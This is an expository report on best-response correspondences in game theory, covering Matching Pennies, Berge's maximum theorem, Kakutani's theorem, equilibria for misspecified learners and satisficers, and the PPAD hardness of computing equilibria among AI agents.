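# Set-Valued Best Responses in Models of Interacting AI Agents

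## Best responses, ties and correspondences

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on the choices of more than one agent. A best response is a policy that maximizes an agent's expected payoff when the other agents' policies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others.

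An agent can have more than one best response. If two actions give the same payoff and no other action gives more, both are best responses, and so is choosing between them by coin toss. A model should therefore use the set of best responses. The size and shape of that set affect whether an equilibrium exists and where a learning process that keeps switching to best responses ends up.

### Agents, games and policies

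The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) treats "players" and "agents" as synonyms. In models of AI systems, an agent may be an idealised maximiser, but it may also be a learning algorithm, a program whose output depends on the source code of other programs, or a language model. A learning algorithm's policy is the mix of actions it currently plays, and its payoff is its reward. A language model's policy is the probability of each answer to a prompt that describes the game. The definition of a best response is the same for all these agents because it refers only to policies and payoffs. An idealised player is assumed to play a best response, but whether a language model does so has to be measured.

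*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. In this report, a strategy, also called a policy, is a rule for what to do in each situation. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a pure policy is just an action. A mixed policy assigns probabilities to the actions, and its payoff is the expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

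Using expected values is an assumption about what agents want, and it affects which options tie. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) compares two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two suspects either stays quiet or informs on the other. A suspect ranks the four outcomes identically in both versions. In the first, the payoffs from best to worst are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so mutual silence (2) is exactly as good as an even chance of the best outcome (3) and mutual betrayal (1). In the second, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so mutual silence is worth 3 and the same gamble is worth only 2.5. Finding where an agent is indifferent therefore requires knowing the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

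### Matching Pennies

Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match, and loses a dollar if they differ. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: Head | Player 2: Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Head** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Tail** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of pure policies is an equilibrium, because the losing player would do better by showing the other side. So let *p* be the probability that player 1 shows Head, and *q* the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's expected payoff is then *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from Head and 1 − 2*q* from Tail.

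Suppose *q* = 0.6. Head earns 0.2 and Tail −0.2, so player 1 should show Head every time. Hedging costs money: showing Head with probability 0.7 earns only 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. At *q* = 0.51 Head's lead has shrunk to 0.02 against −0.02, but Head is still the only best response. At *q* = 0.5 both sides earn zero, and so does every mixture of them. Player 1's best responses, written as values of *p*, are therefore:

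- *p* = 0 if *q* < ½
- every *p* from 0 to 1 if *q* = ½
- *p* = 1 if *q* > ½

Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so the pattern is reversed: *q* = 1 if *p* < ½, every *q* from 0 to 1 if *p* = ½, and *q* = 0 if *p* > ½.

Both graphs can be drawn on a square, with *q* on the horizontal axis and *p* on the vertical axis. Player 1's graph runs along the bottom edge to the middle, goes straight up to the top edge, and follows that edge to the right. Player 2's graph runs down the left edge to half height, crosses the square horizontally, and continues down the right edge. The graphs meet only at the centre. Since an equilibrium is exactly a point on both graphs, the only equilibrium is *p* = *q* = ½. Osborne reaches the same result by elimination. If *q* were below ½, player 1 would always show Tail and player 2 would then always show Head, which would make *q* equal to 1 and contradict the assumption.

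The two graphs cross on their flat stretches, where the players are indifferent. Player 1 earns zero from Head, Tail or any mixture of the two, and so has no payoff reason to prefer *p* = ½ to *p* = 0.9. But *p* = 0.9 cannot be part of an equilibrium, because player 2 could then earn 0.8 a round by showing Tail. It is an old puzzle why an indifferent player would choose exactly the odds that keep the opponent indifferent too. One answer replaces exact best responses with smoothed ones. Osborne also offers an interpretation in which nobody randomises. Each player is drawn at random from a large population, half of whom always show Head and half of whom always show Tail. This makes the mixture easier to picture but does not explain what keeps the halves equal.

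### Which policies are best when actions tie

In Matching Pennies, the best-response set contains either a single action or all mixed strategies. With more actions, it can also fall between these extremes. In every case, **the best responses are exactly the mixtures of the actions tied for the highest expected payoff**.

When the other agents' policies are fixed, each action *a* has an expected payoff *u*(*a*). Let *u*\* be the highest of these payoffs. A mixed policy that plays each action *a* with probability *c*(*a*) earns the average of the payoffs *u*(*a*), weighted by *c*(*a*). This average cannot exceed *u*\*, and it equals *u*\* only if every action with positive probability earns *u*\*. So a policy is a best response if and only if it puts no weight on actions that earn less than *u*\*. Nash used this condition to test for equilibrium. A profile is an equilibrium if and only if every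 pure strategy it uses with positive probability is optimal for its player.

If an agent's three actions have expected payoffs of 3, 3 and 1, any mix of the first two also has an expected payoff of 3. Moving a tenth of the probability to the third action lowers this to 2.8. The best-response set is therefore a line segment whose endpoints are the two tied actions. It would be a triangle if all three actions tied, and a single point if one action were better than the others.

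### Correspondences

Player 1 has infinitely many best responses at *q* = ½, so we describe them with a correspondence instead of an ordinary function, which has only one value at each point. A correspondence Φ assigns to each point *x* a set of points Φ(*x*), and its graph consists of all pairs (*x*, *y*) with *y* in Φ(*x*). We write *B* for the correspondence that takes *q* to player 1's best responses.

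The properties that matter concern the shape of each set and how the set changes as *x* changes. *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity* (Wilkins, 2024), a set of lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin, illustrates the second kind with two correspondences, *F* and *G*. *F*(*x*) is the interval [1, 2] for *x* < 0 and [0, 3] for *x* ≥ 0. *G* is the same except at *x* = 0, where *G*(0) is [1, 2].

| Property | Requirement | Example | Failure |
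|---|---|---|---|
| Convex values | Each set contains every average of its members | *B*, with values {0}, [0, 1] and {1} | Pure best responses only: at *q* = ½ the set is {0, 1}, which lacks ½ |
| Closed graph | If points of the graph converge, their limit is also in the graph | *F* | *G*: 3 is a value at every *x* > 0 but not at 0 |
| Upper hemicontinuity at *x* | Any open set that contains all of Φ(*x*) contains all of Φ at nearby points | *F* at 0 | *G* at 0: the open interval from 0.5 to 2.5 contains [1, 2] but not [0, 3] |
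| Lower hemicontinuity at *x* | Any open set that meets Φ(*x*) meets Φ at nearby points | *G* at 0 | *F* at 0: the open interval from 0 to 0.5 meets [0, 3] but misses [1, 2] |

Loosely, a correspondence is upper hemicontinuous at a point if its set of values does not suddenly expand as one moves away from that point, and lower hemicontinuous if the set does not suddenly shrink. *Correspondences* (Oyama, 2025) describes the same contrast in terms of whether downward or upward jumps are allowed. The best-response correspondence *B* is upper hemicontinuous everywhere, but it is not lower hemicontinuous at *q* = ½, because *p* = 0.3 is a best response there but at no other *q*.

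Having a closed graph is nearly equivalent to being upper hemicontinuous. Wilkins shows the difference with the function that equals 1/*x* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise. The function is not continuous at 0, because its values grow without bound as *x* approaches 0 from above. Its graph is still closed, because those values have no limit that the graph would have to include. The two properties are equivalent for correspondences with closed values in a compact set (in Euclidean space, one that is closed and bounded), where values cannot grow without bound. Mixed policies in finite games are lists of probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These lists form a compact set, so one can use either property.

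Terminology varies across the literature. Oyama writes "semi-continuous" for "hemicontinuous", as many economists do. Wilkins (2018), in *Historical Note on Berge’s Maximum Theorem*, quotes a textbook footnote according to which economists have used five slightly different definitions of upper semicontinuity.

### Berge's maximum theorem

That *B* turned out upper but not lower hemicontinuous is no quirk of Matching Pennies. It follows from a general theorem about maximisation that the French mathematician Claude Berge published in 1959. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be a continuous function, where *x* and *y* range over subsets of Euclidean spaces. For each *x*, let Φ(*x*) be the set of permitted choices of *y*. Suppose Φ(*x*) is always non-empty and compact, and Φ is both upper and lower hemicontinuous. Then:

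1. the maximum *m*(*x*) of *f*(*x*, *y*) over the permitted *y* is a continuous function of *x*;
2. the set *M*(*x*) of choices that attain the maximum is non-empty and compact;
3. the correspondence *M* is upper hemicontinuous.

The economist Gérard Debreu, quoted by Wilkins, interpreted *x* as an agent's environment, *y* as its action and *f* as its gain. In a game, the environment consists of the other agents' policies. An agent may choose any of its mixed policies, whatever the others do, so Φ is constant and therefore continuous. Expected payoff is a sum of products of probabilities and payoffs, so it is also continuous, and every finite game therefore meets the conditions.

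In Matching Pennies, player 1's maximum payoff is |2*q* − 1|. As *q* goes from 0.49 to 0.51, this payoff falls continuously from 0.02 to zero and rises back to 0.02, while the best response jumps from "always Tail" to "always Head". An agent that misjudges which side of the tie it is on therefore loses very little. For example, playing Tail at *q* = 0.51 lowers player 1's payoff by only 0.04. However, the mistake reverses player 2's best response.

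Ties appear suddenly because the best-response set depends on whether the best action has a lead over the runner-up, not on the size of that lead. The lead varies continuously, but even a lead of a billionth excludes the runner-up. When the lead is zero, the set includes the runner-up and every mixture of the two actions. Wilkins gives a geometric version, in which one looks for the point of a square that lies farthest in a given direction. For almost every direction, the answer is a single corner. If the direction is exactly perpendicular to a side, the answer is that whole side, and the slightest rotation reduces it to a corner again.

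If the others' policies *q*₁, *q*₂, … converge to *q*, and an agent's best responses *p*₁, *p*₂, … to them converge to *p*, then *p* is a best response to *q*. For any alternative policy *r*, each *p*ₙ earns at least as much against *q*ₙ as *r* does. Payoffs are continuous, so the inequality also holds in the limit, and *p* earns at least as much against *q* as *r* does. New ties arise when a strict advantage over *r* at every step shrinks to zero in the limit.

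Nash made this argument nine years before Berge's book. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines one profile of strategies as "countering" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash observed that the profiles countering a given one form a convex set and that the graph of the countering relation is closed, so an equilibrium exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

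Upper hemicontinuity also implies that a tie-breaking rule, which picks a single action when several are tied, can be discontinuous only at ties. Oyama shows that if an upper hemicontinuous correspondence has only one value at a point, then any rule that selects a single value everywhere is continuous at that point. Every tie-breaking rule therefore gives the same answer away from ties, and small errors about the other agents have small effects there. No rule is continuous at *q* = ½ in Matching Pennies. For example, a player who always breaks the tie in favour of Tail still switches to Head as soon as *q* exceeds ½.

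### Ties, multiple equilibria and coincidences

People often use "indifference" for several situations that are easy to confuse, including ties and multiple equilibria. A tie is between one agent's best responses to fixed policies of the others, while having multiple equilibria is a property of the whole game. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, but each player has a tie there.

A game can also have multiple equilibria in which no player has tied best responses. In the coordination game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as its first example, Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Both get 1 at (up, left) and at (down, right), and both get 0 otherwise. Those two profiles are equilibria without ties. If Bob plays left, for example, up earns Ann 1 and down earns her 0. Ann is indifferent between the two equilibria, but she cannot choose between them alone,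 so a tie-breaking rule for her actions will not settle which one they reach. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. There, each player's two actions are tied, with an expected payoff of ½.

Ties can also come from equal payoffs in the table, but the one in Matching Pennies does not. Player 1's two payoffs differ against each fixed action of player 2, so the tie arises only because player 2 mixes. If player 1's payoff for two Heads rises from 1 to 2, Head earns 3*q* − 1 and Tail still earns 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the probability that player 2 plays Head. The tie remains but moves from *q* = 0.5 to *q* = 0.4.

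In one of the examples in Nash's 1951 paper, each player's payoff depends only on what the other does: 1 if the other picks the first action and 0 if the other picks the second. Each player's actions are therefore always tied, and every profile of policies is an equilibrium, including the one where both get nothing. Adding a hundredth to player 1's payoff for the first action eliminates every equilibrium in which player 1 ever uses the second. Game theorists call a game generic if its payoffs are typical, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all payoff tables. A generic game can have ties like those in Matching Pennies, but not ties like those in Nash's example.

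A single equilibrium can also depend on a tie in payoffs. In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if both pick their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second action is an equilibrium, but only because a player who deviates alone also gets 0. Nash called this "an example of instability". If player 2 picks the first action even one time in a hundred, player 1 expects 0.01 from the first action and 0 from the second. Small changes to the payoffs also break the tie. If player 1 got 0.01 for choosing the first action while player 2 chose the second, both choosing the second would no longer be an equilibrium. If instead both players got 0.01 when both chose the second action, each would do worse by deviating alone.

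## How Kakutani's theorem proves that an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium is a profile of policies that belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it a fixed point of the best-response correspondence. It is not obvious that one exists, because when one player changes policy, the others' best responses may change too. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani published conditions on a correspondence that guarantee a fixed point, and the best-response correspondence of every finite game with mixed policies meets them.

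### The theorem and its conditions

Let *S* be a non-empty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space. Let Φ assign to each point of *S* a non-empty, convex subset of *S*, and suppose that the graph of Φ is closed. **Then some point *x* of *S* belongs to Φ(*x*).**

Small examples on the unit interval show that the theorem fails if any of these conditions is missing.

| Missing condition | Correspondence | Why it has no fixed point |
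|---|---|---|
| Convex values | On [0, 1]: {1} for *x* < ½, {0, 1} at ½, {0} for *x* > ½ | The values at ½ are 0 and 1, not ½ |
| Closed graph | On [0, 1]: {1} for *x* ≤ ½, {0} for *x* > ½ | The only value at ½ is 1 |
| Compact domain | On the interval from 0 to 1 without 0: {*x*/2} | *x* = *x*/2 only at 0 |
| Convex domain | On [0, ⅓] and [⅔, 1] together: {1 − *x*} | *x* = 1 − *x* only at ½ |

Breaking the tie at ½ in favour of 1 turns the correspondence in the top row into the one below it. This makes the values convex, since a single point is a convex set, but the graph is no longer closed, because 0 is a value just to the right of ½ but not at ½. No tie-breaking rule avoids this problem. Allowing the whole interval [0, 1] at ½ satisfies both conditions and makes ½ a fixed point.

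### From continuous functions to correspondences

Kakutani generalised an older theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, according to which every continuous function *f* from *S* to itself has a fixed point. This is easy to see when *S* is [0, 1]. The difference *f*(*x*) − *x* is at least 0 at the left end and at most 0 at the right end, so it must be 0 somewhere. Brouwer's theorem is much harder to prove in higher dimensions, but Kakutani's follows from it by approximation.

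1. Cut *S* into triangles with sides shorter than 1/*n*. At each corner *v*, choose one point of Φ(*v*).
2. Fill in the rest by averaging. A point inside a small triangle is a weighted average of its three corners, and *f*ₙ assigns to it the same weighted average of the three chosen values. The function *f*ₙ is continuous.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, *f*ₙ has a fixed point *x*ₙ. So *x*ₙ is a weighted average of values that Φ takes at three corners close to *x*ₙ.
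4. Let *n* grow. Because *S* is compact, there is a subsequence along which *x*ₙ, the weights and the three values all converge. The corners converge to the same limit *x* as *x*ₙ, because the triangles shrink. Since the graph is closed, the limits of the three values belong to Φ(*x*). Since Φ(*x*) is convex, their weighted average belongs to it too, and that average is *x*.

In other dimensions, the same argument works with simplices, which generalize the triangle. If *S* is not a simplex, we can enclose it in a large one and extend Φ by giving each point outside *S* the same set of values as the nearest point of *S*. Every fixed point of the extended map is then in *S*, because all of the map's values are in *S*.

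The correspondence with values {1}, [0, 1] and {0} shows what happens at a tie. If [0, 1] is cut into four equal pieces and the value 1 is chosen at ½, the approximating function falls in a straight line from 1 at ½ to 0 at ¾, and its fixed point is 0.6. With eight pieces the fixed point is about 0.556, and with a hundred about 0.505. Each function takes the value 1 at ½, yet the fixed points converge to ½, an even mixture of the two tied values 0 and 1. The mixture arises because each function, between ½ and the next grid point, averages the values at those two points, which are 1 and 0.

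### Checking the conditions for a finite game

In a finite game, let *S* be the set of all profiles of mixed policies. For each profile σ, let Φ(σ) be the set of profiles in which every player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies in σ. Nash used this correspondence in 1950.

- *S* is non-empty and compact, and it is convex because averaging two mixed policies gives another.
- Φ(σ) is never empty. Each player has finitely many actions, so at least one of them has the highest expected payoff.
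- Φ(σ) is convex, because averaging two mixtures of tied actions gives another such mixture.
- The graph is closed, by the limit argument given after Berge's theorem.

By Kakutani's theorem, some profile belongs to its own set of best responses, so the game has an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, *S* is the unit square of pairs (*p*, *q*), the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show Heads. At (0.6, 0.6), Φ contains only the corner (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.7), Φ is the whole edge where *p* = 1. At the centre, Φ is the entire square, and the centre is the only point that belongs to its own set of best responses. If the players could not mix, *S* would consist of only the four corners. That set is not convex, so the theorem would not apply, and none of the corners is an equilibrium.

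### Nash's proof with a continuous map

In 1951 Nash gave a second proof, which needs only Brouwer's theorem. It replaces the jump to a best response with a small, continuous adjustment towards better actions. Suppose a player uses action *a* with probability *c*(*a*). Let *g*(*a*) be the amount by which *a* would earn more than the player's current policy, or 0 if it would not earn more. The player's new probabilities are

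*c*′(*a*) = (*c*(*a*) + *g*(*a*)) / (1 + *G*),

where *G* is the sum of the gains *g* over all the player's actions.

At an equilibrium all gains are zero and nothing changes. Conversely, suppose nothing changes. Each player's current payoff is an average over the actions in use, so at least one of those actions earns no more than the average and has a gain of zero. Its new probability is *c*(*a*)/(1 + *G*). Since this equals *c*(*a*), *G* must be zero, so no action is better than the player's current policy. This holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

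In Matching Pennies, the map takes (0.6, 0.6) to about (0.655, 0.484), while the best responses are at the corner (1, 0). When a player is indifferent, the map keeps that player's current mixture instead of returning a set of values. For example, if *q* = ½, player 1 can't gain by switching to either action, so *p* stays the same.

Applying the map repeatedly does not find the equilibrium here, even though the equilibrium is a fixed point of the map. Near the centre, a profile displaced by (*a*, *b*) moves to one displaced by roughly (*a* + *b*, *b* − *a*), which is about 1.4 times as far from the centre. For example, (0.51, 0.5) moves to (0.51, 0.490), and later profiles continue to spiral outwards.

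### Concave games, continuous actions and Markov games

Models of learning agents often allow more policies than a finite payoff table can list. In a **concave game**, a policy is any point of a compact convex set, such as a price or a list of parameters. Each player's payoff is continuous in everyone's choices and concave in the player's own. If two choices both maximize a player's payoff, concavity implies that their average does too, so the set of best responses is convex and Kakutani's theorem applies. In 1952 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a version in which a player's permitted choices may depend on what the others choose. In 1965 J. B. Rosen allowed any convex set of joint choices and showed that the equilibrium is unique under a stronger form of concavity. Finite games are a special case, because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities. The payoff of a neural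 network is usually not concave in its parameters, so the theorem covers mixtures over parameter settings but not single settings.

If the actions form a continuum, such as all bids between 0 and 1, a mixed policy is a probability distribution over infinitely many actions, and the set of these distributions has infinitely many dimensions. Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to such spaces in 1952. Their extension implies that a game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed policies. The continuity condition excludes auctions, for example, because a bidder's payoff jumps when the bid passes a rival's.

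A **Markov game** is a game with several states, in which the players' joint action determines the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly uses this model. A stationary policy assigns a mixture of actions to each state, regardless of what happened before. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that a Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies if players discount future payoffs.

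Convexity is harder to show here, because a player's total payoff need not be concave in its own policy. For example, an agent might be able to quit for a payoff of −1 or continue for a payoff of 0, with payoffs discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round. Its total payoff is 0 if it never quits and −1 if it quits at once, but about −0.91 if it quits with probability ½ each round, which is well below the average of −0.5. The set of best responses is still convex. Once the other players' policies are fixed, each state has an optimal value, and a stationary policy is optimal exactly if, in every state, it uses only actions that attain that value. The player can mix tied actions independently in each state, so the optimal policies form a convex set. Discounting ensures that the optimal values vary continuously with the others' policies, so the best-response correspondence has a closed graph.

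Kakutani's theorem is still the usual tool when researchers add new features to such games. In *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it for games with many similar agents, who may randomise over actions and who each plan for the worst case in a set of possible transition probabilities. Their proof covers any finite number of agents. They also show that, as this number grows, limits of these equilibria are equilibria of the mean-field game, in which each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population.

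### An existence proof for agents with wrong models

A learning agent may rely on a wrong model of its environment that no amount of data will correct, because the true model is not among those it considers. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe where such learning can settle. In this equilibrium, the agent's policy is optimal according to its model, and the model is the best fit to the data that the policy produces. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies related equilibria among agents that play against one another. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) proves that a Berk–Nash equilibrium exists for one agent in a discounted decision problem with finitely many states and actions.

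For each model θ, let *BR*(θ) be the set of policies that would be optimal if θ were true. For each policy π, let Θ\*(π) be the set of models that fit best under π. Zhu and Han measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and predicted probabilities, averaged over the situations that π brings about. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the correspondence that maps (π, θ) to the set of all pairs with a policy from *BR*(θ) and a model from Θ\*(π).

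Several actions or several models can tie for best. Tied actions cause no difficulty, because the agent may mix them freely in each state, as in Fink's theorem. The agent cannot mix models in the same way, so Zhu and Han assume that the set of models is convex and that the misfit is a convex function of the model. The best-fitting models then form a convex set. They also assume that every policy leads to a unique long-run distribution over states and that this distribution varies continuously with the policy.

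In the following example, an equilibrium exists only because the agent can randomize when two actions tie. The agent repeatedly chooses A or B and then sees whether a light turns green. The true probability of green is 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B, but the agent assumes that its choice has no effect and estimates a single probability θ. Action A pays 2 if the light is green and 0 otherwise, and B always pays 1, so the agent prefers A if θ is above ½ and B if θ is below ½. If it always plays A, it estimates θ = 0.2 and prefers B. If it always plays B, it estimates θ = 0.8 and prefers A. Playing A with probability *p* leads to the estimate θ = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so the only equilibrium is *p* = ½ with θ = ½. At this equilibrium, the agent believes that both actions earn 1 on average, although A actually earns 0.4.

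Now suppose the agent considers only two models, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. No pair of a policy and a model is an equilibrium any more, because the best action under each model produces data that the other model fits better. The existence theorem requires a convex set of models, and a finite list is convex only if it has a single member. This leaves a gap in Zhu and Han's paper, which assumes a finite list for computation. Esponda and Pouzo's original definition avoids the problem because it allows a belief spread over several best-fitting models. At *p* = ½ both models fit equally well, and an agent that gives each a probability of ½ is indifferent between A and B, so this policy and belief form an equilibrium.

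### Approximate maximisers and satisficers

Kakutani's theorem depends only on the shape of the response sets, so it can also apply to agents that do not maximise. Cleo Nardo's essay *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* defines equilibrium for players with any rule that assigns a set of acceptable options to each decision problem. The essay does not apply Kakutani's theorem, but with mixed policies it is easy to check which rules meet the theorem's conditions.

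An approximate maximiser accepts every policy whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. The set of these policies is non-empty and convex, and the graph is closed because policies exactly ε below the best are included. A satisficer accepts every policy whose expected payoff is at least some threshold. Its sets are also convex and its graph is closed, but a set is empty if no policy reaches the threshold. In Matching Pennies, for example, player 1 can always reach a threshold of 0, but cannot reach 0.1 when player 2 tosses a fair coin. Nardo's satisficers avoid this problem by comparing each option with a fixed anchor option, which is itself always acceptable.

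If both players in Matching Pennies are satisfied with a payoff of 0, any profile in which at least one of them tosses a fair coin is an equilibrium. These equilibria form a cross in the unit square. If both players maximise instead, the only equilibrium is the centre of the cross. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that insists on strictly more than its threshold, because a sequence of acceptable policies can converge to one that earns exactly the threshold. It also doesn't cover an approximate maximiser that never randomises.

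### What the theorem leaves open

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not limit how many there are. The coordination game between Ann and Bob has three equilibria, two in pure policies and one mixed, and the theorem does not select among them. The proof requires choosing a value at every corner and then a convergent subsequence, and different choices can lead to different equilibria.

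The proof also gives no fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium. It uses Brouwer's theorem only to establish that a fixed point exists. Farina remarks in the MIT lecture notes *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that every known proof that equilibria exist relies on Brouwer's theorem. Computational complexity theory offers an explanation for the lack of a fast algorithm.

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of well-known problems. A later article version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* explains that NP-hardness does not suit equilibria because it concerns problems whose instances may or may not have a solution, and every game has an equilibrium. Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined the class **PPAD** in 1994, for problems in which a solution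 must exist for the same reason that a path with a beginning must have an end.

The standard problem in the class PPAD is End-of-Line, which *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states as follows. One circuit computes a successor for each string of *r* bits, and another computes a predecessor. The string of all zeros has a successor but no predecessor, so it begins a line. The task is to find another string at which a line begins or ends. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but walking along the line may take up to 2ʳ steps, which is about 10³⁰ when *r* = 100. PPAD consists of the problems that one can translate into End-of-Line in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

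Finding a fixed point can be turned into following such a line. We cut a triangle into small ones, as in the proof above, and give each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which the function moves it. We then choose two of the colours and walk from one small triangle to the next, crossing only edges with one end in each colour. The path never branches, and it ends at a small triangle with all three colours. The function moves the corners of that triangle in conflicting directions, so the triangle contains an approximate fixed point.

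In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved that finding an equilibrium in games with four or more players is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD. They reduced the problem of finding a Brouwer fixed point to that of finding an equilibrium, by building games in which the players' mixed policies carry out the arithmetic of a hard Brouwer function. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then proved that the two-player case is also PPAD-complete.

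For two players, the PPAD result covers exact equilibria, but with three players the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. Computing them exactly is complete for another class, FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. For three players, the PPAD result covers approximate equilibria instead, in which no player can gain more than a small ε by deviating. An approximate equilibrium need not be close to an exact one. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* contains a game with an approximate equilibrium that is far from the game's only exact equilibrium.

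Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, extended these results to correspondences. Finding an approximate Kakutani fixed point is PPAD-complete, so set values do not make the problem harder than it is for functions. Equilibria of concave games are in PPAD too, and finding them is PPAD-hard even if payoffs are strongly concave polynomials. With a strongly concave payoff a player has exactly one best response to any choices of the others. **Ties are therefore not what makes equilibria hard to compute.**

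Finding a particular kind of equilibrium can be even harder. In a generic two-player game, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In the coordination game, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD. PPADS corresponds to finding the end of a line, given the start of one, while for PPAD the start of another line is also a valid answer.

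### How strong the evidence for hardness is

No one has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms. They would all have one if P equalled NP, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) still described that question as open on 3 December 2026. The best evidence that PPAD problems are hard comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions. One of them relies on the difficulty of both repeated squaring and solving linear equations with small random errors.

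Settling for an approximate equilibrium makes the computation easier only up to a point. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best known polynomial-time algorithm for two players guarantees that neither can gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy. The bound is about 0.5 for three players and approaches 1, which guarantees nothing, as the number of players grows. This may be unavoidable. They show that if End-of-Line takes roughly exponential time, then for any ε below 1 there is a number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time.

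That proviso is related to the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about logical puzzles. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms reduce the exponent only by slowly growing factors. The assumption about End-of-Line already allows for savings of that size, so the algorithms don't contradict it.

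The problem is also hard when a few agents are allowed to play badly. An OpenAI model proved the PCP conjecture for PPAD, and the proof is in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). As *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains, the conjecture is that finding a solution to a circuit is PPAD-hard even if the solution may violate a fixed fraction of the gates. Earlier work had shown that the conjecture implies a hardness result for networks in which each player has two actions and interacts with three others. In these networks, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which all but a small fixed share of the players are close to a best response.

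These limits apply to learning agents as well as to anyone computing an equilibrium directly. A learning process that came close to equilibrium in every game within a polynomial number of steps, each quick to compute, would itself be a fast algorithm for approximating equilibria. But these hardness results describe the worst case, and equilibria are easy to compute in some important classes of games. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, in polynomial time. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that finding a close approximation to an equilibrium becomes PPAD-complete when each side in such a game is a team of two.

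## When best-response sets lose convexity or continuity

Kakutani's theorem requires convex best-response sets and a closed graph. Agents that mix freely and have continuous payoffs meet both conditions, but many agents can't mix freely. Some forget what they have already done, and others must commit to one deterministic policy or one neural network. In auctions and price wars, payoffs are discontinuous where two bids or prices are equal. In each of these cases, a game may have no equilibrium.

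### An agent that forgets its first move

A user calls an agent twice, and each time the agent outputs a bit, 0 or 1. By the second call, the agent has forgotten the first bit. An opponent who sees neither bit guesses 0 or 1. The agent wins 1 from the opponent if its two bits match and differ from the guess, and wins nothing otherwise.

Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that the agent outputs 1 at the first and second calls, and *q* the probability that the opponent guesses 1. The agent's expected payoff is

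*xy*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*q*.

Against an even guess, *q* = ½, its options compare as follows.

| Agent's policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 00 | ½ |
| 11 | ½ |
| 01 or 10 | 0 |
| A fair coin at each call | ¼ |

The plans 00 and 11 tie for best. Their average, *x* = *y* = ½, earns only half as much, because the two coins disagree half the time. The best-response set therefore consists of two separate points and is not convex.

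The game has no equilibrium. If *q* is below ½, the agent's only best response is 11, but then the opponent should always guess 1. If *q* is above ½, the same argument applies with the bits reversed. If *q* is exactly ½, the agent must play 00 or 11 for certain, and the opponent would do better to guess that bit than to toss a coin.

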